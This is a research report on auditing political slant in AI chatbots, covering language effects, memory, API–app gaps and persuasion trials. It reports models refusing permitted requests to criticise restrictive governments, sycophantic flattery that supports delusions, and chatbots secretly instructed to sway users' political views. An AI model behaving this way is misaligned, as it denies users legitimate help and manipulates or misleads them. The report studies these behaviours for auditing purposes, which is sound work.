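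Waight and colleagues used a similar design in the fourth of their six studies. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, such as whether a leader is a dictator or whether a parliament represents the people. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. On 70 questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they picked the answer to the Chinese question 52.8% of the time, which is no different from chance.

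The difference of 22.5 percentage points is strong evidence that the effect is specific to the subject. But the control questions about other countries include Russia and North Korea, so they are not perfectly neutral. In a larger test with judge models, several chatbots also gave more favourable answers about those two countries in Chinese, while answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. If Chinese media favour China's partners too, subtracting the 52.8% removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

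In that larger test, the judges picked the Chinese answer about China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for its larger Claude Opus. Correcting the judges' errors with a sample of human labels barely changed the results. As in the training experiment, these percentages measure how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

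The researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. The choice of chatbot can therefore matter at least as much as the choice of language.

In their fifth study, Waight and colleagues replaced their own questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from recorded ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese. The effect therefore isn't limited to artificial questions such as "Is China an autocracy?"

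Few conversations are about such subjects, however. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the ChatGPT dataset began with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, in 46 and for information or an opinion in 29. An audit consisting only of questions would miss writing requests, the most common type in this sample.

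### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media influence chatbots, the pattern should also appear in other countries where the government controls the press. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. This rule excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic because many governments influence what people write in them. For each country, the researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about the country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the local language.

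The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the local language. The pattern held with five other measures of censorship and media freedom. It was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with Claude, which the researchers attribute to its reluctance to judge political figures.

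The study has 4,941 pairs of answers but covers only 37 countries, six of which are in the category with the least press freedom: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. The differences remained when the researchers allowed for correlation between answers about the same country. The original models date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues also repeated the fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available when they published, and report the same pattern.

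Waight and colleagues accept that each study could have more harmless explanations. People may simply write more favorably about their own country in their own language, without any government involvement. But that would also make Danish answers more favorable to Denmark, and answers for free countries generally show no such effect. The pattern could also come from the English answers, if English text is more favorable to free countries. To test this, the researchers compared the local languages with Spanish and Chinese instead, and got similar results except when they compared Claude Sonnet's local-language answers with its Chinese ones.

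A free press could also produce part of the pattern, because competing newspapers have a reason to print bad news about their own government. This would make local-language answers harsher in free countries, even if propaganda had no effect elsewhere. The amount of available text is another concern, since Tajik and Turkmen have little text online and their countries have little press freedom. However, Estonian and Icelandic are small languages too, and their countries have a much freer press.

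Waight and colleagues argue that state influence on training text best explains the results of all six studies together. Their case is convincing for China, because they found the state's wording in training text and showed experimentally that such text changes a model's answers. For the other 37 countries they have only the correlation. Companies could remove the gap between languages, for instance by having the chatbot translate every question into English first, but this would hide the influence of state media on the model without removing it.

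### An audit that points the other way

The name-swapping audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, from January 2026, found that chatbots do not judge a country more favorably in its own language. It tested 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese. Each model read sentences about a country, such as one where its funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof, and was asked whether the country was credible. The right answer is "no" whichever country the sentence names, so any answer that changes with the name shows bias.

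Language affected the size of the bias but mostly did not change its direction. The average bias was 0.203 standard deviations in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. In all three languages, the models treated right-wing politicians and non-Western countries less favourably than left-wing politicians and Western countries. Chinese names scored 0.021 in English but −0.054 in Chinese, and Russian names scored 0.001 in English but −0.031 in Russian. These scores are close to the average of zero, but the pattern is the opposite of what Waight and colleagues found.

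The audits probably conflict mainly because they used different tasks. A question such as "Is China an autocracy?" makes the model rely on what it learned in training, including from any state media. The sentences in the name-swapping audit already contain the evidence, so that test measures whether a country's reputation distorts how the model interprets them. A model could repeat a government's description of its political system and still readily accept bad news about that government. Elbouanani and colleagues warn against applying their results to open-ended answers.

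The studies also tested different models. Waight and colleagues mainly tested commercial chatbots, while Elbouanani and colleagues tested open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families. An open model with little Chinese training text might apply associations from English when it answers in Chinese. Aya's results support this idea, since it was trained partly on text translated from English and was about as biased in other languages as in English. But Qwen comes from a Chinese company, so a shortage of Chinese text is unlikely to explain every model's result.

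Scoring could also produce a conflict. Elbouanani and colleagues measure each country against the average of all countries in the same language. Suppose that China's raw score rises from 0.20 in English to 0.30 in Chinese, while the average country's rises from 0.20 to 0.40. A direct comparison would show that the model's answers are more favorable to China in Chinese. Relative to other countries, though, China would have fallen from average to 0.10 below average. This can't be the whole explanation, because Waight and colleagues found no general rise for other countries in Chinese.

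Giving the same models both sets of questions and scoring the answers by both methods would show whether the results still differ by task. If they do, an auditor of news answers should give more weight to the open-ended questions, which are closer to what users ask. Neither audit covered answers based on web search.

### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the audit of same-day news that Stanford HAI summarised, used web search and compared languages. It took articles from six BBC services on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day, an AI model turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the language of the service. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions.

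| BBC service | Average of six models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US & Canada (English) | 91.3% | 96.6% | 88.6% |
| Turkish | 90.0% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| Russian | 89.9% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Arabic | 89.2% | 97.7% | 87.4% |
| Afrique (French) | 88.9% | 94.9% | 85.7% |
| Hindi | 79.3% | 90.0% | 75.4% |

All six models did worst in Hindi. Results in the other four non-English languages were within 2.4 points of English, so the large gap was specific to Hindi. The models wrote Hindi fluently, and as described earlier, over 70% of the errors across all languages came from retrieval.

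When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any single Hindi news outlet. English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations, and the most cited Hindi outlet, Aaj Tak, received 2.2%. Both shares are small, and the Hindi outlets combined may well have received more than English Wikipedia.

Reliance on English sources can't fully explain the poor results in Hindi either. English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, yet accuracy in those languages was close to accuracy in English. The Hindi questions may have been harder to answer from English sources, because many of the errors concerned village-level events or statements by people the English-language press rarely covers.

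Each service's questions came from its own articles, so the topics differed along with the language. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, which were difficult in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The audit therefore measures how well chatbots serve people who follow the news in Hindi, but not how the answers would change if the same person asked in English. An auditor could measure that by translating the Hindi questions into English and asking them again.

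All the questions also came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search results towards English pages. Suzgun and colleagues list four possible causes of the preference for English sources: English pages may dominate coverage of these events, the models may have learned mostly from English text, the search engine may rank English pages higher, or the models may write their searches in English. Outsiders can't separate these causes without access to the search systems. But if a chatbot shows its search terms, an auditor can at least check which language it searches in.

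Turning off web search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on the English questions, but by as little as 15 points on the Hindi ones (for GPT-5). Search seems to have helped least in Hindi, where it was most needed. Multiple-choice questions also make chatbots look more accurate than they are. When the researchers removed the answer options on one day in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, and GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 points, though on only 25 questions.

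The false-premise test, described earlier, covered only English, with 100 questions for each of four models. One question attributed a figure from a BBC article to the wrong organisation, and the correct response was that there was not enough information to answer. Models that flagged more false premises did not necessarily give more correct responses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but gave the correct response to only 46% of the questions. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but had the best score. GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises.

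The test covered a single language, but it matters for comparisons between languages because a translation error can create a false premise. If an auditor's translator gives a minister the wrong title, some chatbots will accept the error and others won't. The resulting gap would look like a difference between languages.

### Which language's sources the chatbot uses

To isolate the effect of a source's language, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, invented a festival and a war that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They wrote conflicting accounts of each and translated all of them into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Because every document was available in all five languages, a search system with no language preference would return about 20% of its documents in the language of the question, but 68% of the top ten documents were in that language.

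The researchers then gave chatbots two conflicting documents in different languages. When one was in the language of the question, 42% of answers followed that document and 30% followed the other. Only 9% included information from both. The preference was strongest for broad requests such as "tell me everything about the festival", where the figures were 57% and 25%. It nearly disappeared when the question was about a fact that only one document contained. A user can therefore get the account in the other language by asking about it specifically, but only if they know it exists.

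These results seem to contradict the heavy use of English sources in Hindi answers, probably because the supply of documents differed. In the experiment, every language had the same number of documents, while the real web may have no accessible Hindi page about an event. When neither document matched the language of the question, the chatbots tended to favour languages with more text online, using English documents 49% of the time and Arabic ones 40%. The experiment used models from 2024 and simpler search methods than those in commercial chatbots, so current systems may behave differently.

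Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025) describes how researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Copilot relied disproportionately on British and American media, such as the BBC and The Economist, even when the questions were not in English. Almost 40% of its citations to professional news media named the wrong source, contained a factual error, or did both.

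The Swedish answers relied heavily on English-language sources and cited none of Sweden's large commercial news outlets, although these had covered the election. The researchers attributed this to the publishers' decision to block AI crawlers. They sent every question from Sweden, which should have favoured Swedish pages, so the user's location can't explain the shortage. But the Swedish location may have reduced the number of Taiwanese sources in the answers to the Chinese questions.

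### Criticising leaders in English

Chatbots can favour authoritarian governments even when the language of the prompts stays the same. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether chatbots would help users criticise governments and leaders around the world. The board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten models for material such as protest flyers and poems. The prompts were in English, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

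On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that protect free speech and roughly 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. In an example from the Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China.

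By the standard of equal treatment, this is a clear bias in favour of restrictive governments. The cause is uncertain. The board suggested that the models may have learned the bias from their training data or that companies may be avoiding legal risk. The models may also have been tuned to avoid harm. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a chatbot may refuse in order to protect a user who could be there.

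A refusal also differs from a favourable answer. A chatbot could describe China as an autocracy when asked in English and still refuse to write a pamphlet against Xi Jinping. Auditors who leave refusals out of their comparisons, as Waight and colleagues did with real users' questions, would miss this kind of bias. Auditors could next repeat the requests in Thai, Arabic and Chinese to see whether the people these governments rule get more refusals or fewer.

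### Languages with little text online

Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and belong mainly to one country. These languages are also the hardest to audit. Their study of 37 countries includes Tajik, Turkmen, Haitian Creole and Maltese, which makes it one of the broader tests of smaller languages. But they dropped languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which probably excluded some of the languages in which chatbots perform worst. Sharma and colleagues left out Swahili and similar languages because creating the documents was too difficult.

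In such languages an auditor should avoid machine translation and judge models as far as possible, since both are likely to be unreliable. Local journalists could write 50 questions and translate them into English. Bilingual readers could then compare each pair of answers, as the research assistants did for China. If they found the local-language answer more favourable to the government on 75% of the questions, the margin of error would be about 12 points, small enough to rule out chance. A result of 60% would have a margin of about 14 points and could be due to chance. The readers should also record how often the chatbot refuses, answers in another language or writes something they can't understand, because a judge model could easily score such answers as neutral.

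## Testing with real users: personalised answers and changes of opinion

An auditor needs to recruit participants to find out what a chatbot shows someone who has used it for months, or whether a slanted answer changes anyone's mind. The auditor can't learn either by sending questions from a fresh account. In an *account-based audit*, participants send the questions from their own accounts. In an *opinion trial*, the auditor randomly assigns participants to different chatbots, or to none, and measures their opinions afterwards.

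### Comparing answers with and without memory

A chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so an answer with memory and an answer without it could differ by chance. To allow for this, the Algorithms+Elections Project had each of its 160 participants send every question four times between 31 October and 3 November 2026, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. The researchers then calculated:

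memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers in the same setting

Suppose the two answers with memory score −1.5 and −1.0, and the two without score −0.5 and 0. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which average 1.0. Two answers in the same setting differ by 0.5. Memory therefore accounts for 0.5 points of the average gap, and ordinary variation for the other 0.5.

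In the real data, the memory effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. This figure shows that memory changes the slant, but not in which direction. A separate comparison found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. If the shift is equal on both sides, memory moves the answers that Democrats and Republicans receive apart by about 0.2 standard deviations.

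These effects are small. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. But a small average effect can include a few large shifts. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, and one rated −3 with memory on that recommended the Democratic candidate. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) raises the worry that memory could insulate people from the truth, but the average result falls well short of that.

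The project calls its results preliminary, and the shift towards the user's own party is the less certain of the two. An answer generated with memory may mention the user's job or town, which would show the judges that it was personalised. Participants could also hide parts of an answer before sharing it, and they may have hidden more of the personal ones.

The choice of baseline also matters. The project's summary compares the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers without memory, while its diagram uses pairs from either setting as the baseline. If memory made answers more erratic without shifting their average slant, the summary's comparison would still show an effect. The result on the user's own party doesn't have this problem, because random variation has no consistent direction.

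Auditors can also create accounts with a chosen history. CyberScoop describes a test by the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, which put basic election questions to Google's AI search from private browsing windows and from accounts that had visited election-sceptical websites. The auditor fully controls this kind of history, but it may not resemble any real user's.

### How far the API differs from the app

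Most audits use the API, so it matters how well API answers predict what people see. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, then sent the same prompts to the same models through the API. When the prompt asked for companies to consider, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers users received. An auditor with only the API data would have concluded that nearly everyone gets the same recommendations.

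None of these prompts was about politics, and the apps' system instructions or search tools could explain some of the gap. The researchers also simulated users by adding a short description of a person to each API prompt, which made the recommendations even more varied than those from real accounts. Simulated users can restore the variety that the API lacks, but the auditor still needs some real accounts to check that simulated users get the same answers as the people they represent.

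Personalisation doesn't explain the whole difference between the apps and the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) turned off memory and chat history and sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other. Across seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the API scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher on nine benchmarks. These included tests of social bias and sycophancy, but not of political slant. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system instructions nor changing settings such as temperature reliably closed the gap. However, the copies may have been out of date, and outsiders can't confirm that an app and an API run exactly the same model.

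An auditor can't apply a fixed correction to API results, because the difference between the API and the app can change direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used one model to play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the app. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the app showed more harmful behaviour than the API. When they tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and agreement between the human graders was moderate.

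The choice between API and app can also affect an audit of sources. The Decoder reports that Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared the news sources in ChatGPT's web version with those in the API. Welt and Bild made up about 13% of references in the web version and 2% in the API. Both are conservative German outlets owned by Axel Springer, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI. An auditor who used only the API would have found little sign that licensing deals affect which sources ChatGPT cites.

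### Leading questions

Left-wing and right-wing users probably also word their questions differently. The Princeton audit gave everyone the same questions, which political scientists had chosen, so it measures the effect of memory but not of users' own wording. To measure both, an auditor can have people from each party send a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each question. In this invented example, the scores again run from −3 to +3.

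| | Left-leaning wording | Right-leaning wording |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat's account | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Republican's account | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Changing the wording shifts the answer's score by 1.2 points, and changing the account shifts it by 0.4. The average of all four scores, −0.2, is the lean that remains once the effects of wording and account cancel out. If both users ask in their own words, the Democrat's answer scores −1.0 and the Republican's +0.6. Wording accounts for three-quarters of that 1.6-point gap, and an audit with identical questions would detect only the other quarter. To get realistic wordings, the auditor could ask participants to write their own question about tariffs before showing them the standard one.

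Leading questions also affect search engines. Poudel and Weninger (2026) found in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* that ideologically driven queries worsened the bias in search results. An auditor should therefore send both wordings to a search engine too. If the change in wording moves the average slant of the search results by 0.9 points, the chatbot in the example adds only 0.3 points to the effect that search already had.

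A chatbot can agree with the user as well as with the wording of the question. The sycophancy test that Wang, Baumann and colleagues used presents a personal dispute as one person tells it, then a version with the moral roles reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is probably responding to who is asking rather than to the facts. An auditor could adapt this test by describing a quarrel between a Democrat and a Republican, once from each side.

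Such agreement may appear only after several exchanges. Kirgis and colleagues found that two conversations could contain almost the same amount of a behaviour but at very different points. In the app, for example, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek outside help peaked at the fourth turn. An audit that stops after one answer will miss anything that develops later.

### Designing a trial of opinion change

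A slanted answer may have no effect on the person who reads it. Measuring the effect requires a control group, because people can change their stated opinions for many reasons. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment with 83 people, 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. Without the balanced group, all the changes in the first group would seem to be due to the disagreement.

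The choice of control group determines what a trial measures:

| Control group | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No conversation | The whole effect of using the chatbot |
| Writing about the subject without help | The chatbot's effect beyond that of thinking about the subject |
| A chat about an unrelated subject | The effect of the political content |
| A balanced chat about the same subject | The effect of the slant |
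| A search engine or encyclopedia | The effect of switching to a chatbot |

The alternative task should take similar effort. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), which tested debates and discussions with GPT-5.1, participants rated mental effort on a nine-point scale at 7.02 for the AI conversations and 6.41 for the writing tasks.

Even with a good control group, random assignment doesn't show which part of a conversation changed someone's mind. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same uncivil chatbot. Their conversations will differ because they write different things. If participants who saw more slanted answers also changed their opinions more, their own remarks may have caused both the slant and the change.

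The researchers should measure opinions before the conversation, right after it and again some weeks later. With only an immediate survey, they can't tell a lasting change from a passing impression or from a participant's wish to please them. They should also choose the main outcome in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever one changed. Stated opinions are easy to collect, but actions are more convincing evidence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes trials that measured outcomes such as signing real petitions and donating money. In the control condition, participants chatted about subjects such as recycling.

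Small effects require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each:

| Effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.28 standard deviations | 200 |
| 0.14 standard deviations | 800 |
| 0.034 standard deviations | 13,600 |

Measuring people's opinions beforehand reduces the sample size required. If their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts it by 64%.

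### When nobody tells the chatbot to take a side

To test whether latent bias affects opinions, researchers must let the chatbot answer without telling it to favour a side or persuade. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) did this before the 2024 American election. 695 registered voters discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges, while another 240 wrote down their own thoughts. Before and after the conversation, the participants who talked to a model divided 100% between the two candidates to show how far they leaned towards each.

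All three models favoured Biden, and his average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Compared with the control group, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. This is a better measure of how far opinions moved than the paper's other figure, which shows Biden's lead growing from 0.7 to 4.6 points. That figure is much larger because the researchers counted an undecided participant who moved from 50% to 51% for Biden as a new Biden voter.

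The control group wrote alone instead of talking to a balanced chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of slant from the effect of the rest of the conversation. Undecided participants who got more pro-Biden answers did move further towards him, but Trump supporters showed no such pattern. The trial measured opinions only immediately afterwards, and Potter and colleagues point out that the effects of ordinary campaigning tend to fade and are weaker close to an election.

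Reading a single text can shift opinions too. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read factually accurate accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, written by either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. Readers of GPT-4o's default accounts gave slightly more liberal answers on related issues than readers of Wikipedia, by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, or 0.14 standard deviations. Accounts that GPT-4o was prompted to write with a liberal framing had twice that effect.

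In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, senior author Daniel Karell calls the effects modest. The result for the default accounts also warrants caution. If the four groups were equal, each had about 480 people, well short of the 800 needed to detect an effect of 0.14 reliably, and small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default accounts had no significant effect on any of them, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. These findings are hard to reconcile with an overall effect. The trial also used only two events, so the result may partly reflect those particular texts.

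Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found no effect of a chatbot's unprompted slant on people's support for policy proposals in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, since updated with 2026 models. Each of 1,523 Americans considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned them to no conversation, a balanced chatbot, or a model whose survey answers leaned left or right on that topic. The leaning models either behaved naturally or had hidden instructions to argue their side. After a three-minute conversation, or none, participants said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

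Models behaving naturally shifted people's opinions by −0.2 percentage points, where a positive number means a shift towards the model's side. Instructing models to argue a side added 10.6 points. The paper's overall effect of 3.5 points combines the two, so it comes from the instructed models. The balanced chatbot had no detectable effect compared with no conversation. The confidence interval for the natural models, converted in line with the paper's other results, is about −1.8 to +1.4 points, so an effect of one point remains possible.

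The null result may be partly due to a lack of slant in the conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the models by their answers to survey questions, but only 50% of the natural conversations ended on the side those answers predicted, compared with 60% of the instructed ones. A model that leaned left on a questionnaire may have given a balanced account in the chat. The models in Potter and colleagues' trial, however, consistently favoured Biden. That trial also used a 100-point scale, which records small shifts that a choice between "support" and "oppose" would miss. The trials suggest that unprompted slant has at most a small immediate effect, and none shows that the effect lasts.

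### When the chatbot has instructions to lean or persuade

Instructions can make a chatbot much more politically biased than it would otherwise be. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, then had 299 Americans discuss a city budget with it. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. After talking to the liberal version, Republicans raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These changes are relative to people's first budgets, but most were also significant compared with the neutral version.

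All three versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different things, such as safety in the conservative version and fairness in the liberal one. This slant was similar in kind to the one in the Princeton audit, but far stronger. About 54% of participants who talked to a biased version noticed the bias, but noticing it did not seem to protect them from its influence. The evidence on protection is tentative, because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would notice.

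The same trial shows that the opinions of a "neutral" control group can also shift. On little-known topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral version shifted participants from both parties to the left, and the liberal version had no further effect. If the researchers had compared the two versions without measuring opinions beforehand, they would have missed this shift.

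An opinionated tool can influence people even if they do the writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,506 participants in which a writing assistant suggested text saying that social media was good or bad for society. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the views they gave in a later survey.

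The largest effects come from models instructed to persuade. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a study in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. A chatbot built to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a much larger project, with nearly 77,000 British participants. The project's paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points more persuasive than a written message from the same model. These are relative gains of 41% and 52%, which implies effects of about 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a message.

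These trials show how much a company or campaign could influence people on purpose, but they don't measure the effect of an unintended lean. They also require participants to discuss politics for several minutes, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a more realistic case in a field experiment. For eight weeks, a chatbot with secret instructions argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one point on a 100-point scale if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points.

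The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. They point out that many people avoid political content when they can, and that those who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. A company could have a larger effect by making its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue harder. But persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders could detect it.

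### Effects on knowledge, false beliefs and polarisation

People may learn as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two randomly chosen political issues, according to the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held for all four issues in the study and even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive.

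Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, studied two nationally representative American samples. They found that people who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

These results are good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave voters misinformed. Chatbots could still affect voters' opinions, because an accurate answer can be slanted, so a trial should measure knowledge and opinion separately.

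Chatbots can also correct firmly held false beliefs. Potter and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 significantly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted more than two months. The follow-up makes this experiment stronger evidence of lasting change than trials that stop after the conversation. But the researchers designed the chatbot to persuade, so people who ask ordinary questions about a conspiracy theory might not change their minds as much.

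Some designs may reduce hostility between parties as well. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots from their own political side or the opposing side that either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations. Participants didn't always recognise disagreement from a chatbot on their own side, perhaps because it was so polite, but the results held among those who clearly did.

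A chatbot can help without arguing a position. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an assistant suggested rewordings to people during heated political conversations with each other. They could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their own text. The suggestions improved the conversations and increased people's commitment to *democratic reciprocity*, the willingness to respect opponents' right to hold and express their views.

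## Estimating effects across many users and over time

The trials in the previous section suggest that unprompted slant moves a reader's opinion by a couple of points at most. A shift that small could still matter if chatbots move millions of people the same way, or if their answers become training text for later models.

### Why shared leans don't cancel out

If someone reads ten newspapers that each lean about 10 points on an issue, some to the left and some to the right, independently of one another, most of the leans cancel and the average typically leans only about 3 points. Ten chatbots that each lean 4 points in the same direction have a larger average lean, 4 points, because their leans don't cancel. The same applies to the average across a population in which each person uses a different source.

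For n sources, the size of the average lean depends on how strongly the individual leans are correlated:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Here σ² is the variance of each source's lean, and ρ is the correlation between any two sources, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The average of ten sources has a variance of 0.10σ² at ρ = 0 and 0.82σ² at ρ = 0.8. If σ is 10 points, as in the newspaper example, the average typically leans by 3.2 points at ρ = 0 and 9.1 at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, ten sources reduce the variance only as much as about 1.2 independent ones would, and adding more hardly helps because the variance can't fall below 0.8σ².

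The formula applies to leans that vary from issue to issue around zero. If every source leans left on every issue, the constant part of that lean doesn't shrink. An average can also hide the harm done by leans that differ. For instance, a sycophantic chatbot could push two halves of a country apart without moving the average.

### How alike different chatbots are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this error.

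For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research. The method can also produce a high correlation without any shared bias. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two people who independently answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors.

Copies of a single model do not make independent errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

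*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people would probably converge on them too. But more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, so answers may become less varied as models improve.

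Written answers are harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and found that answers from different models averaged 71–82% similarity in meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request score high on this scale, typically 70–72% even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, but neither study compared the models with people. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how alike models seem depends on the researcher's baseline for independence and choice of models and questions.

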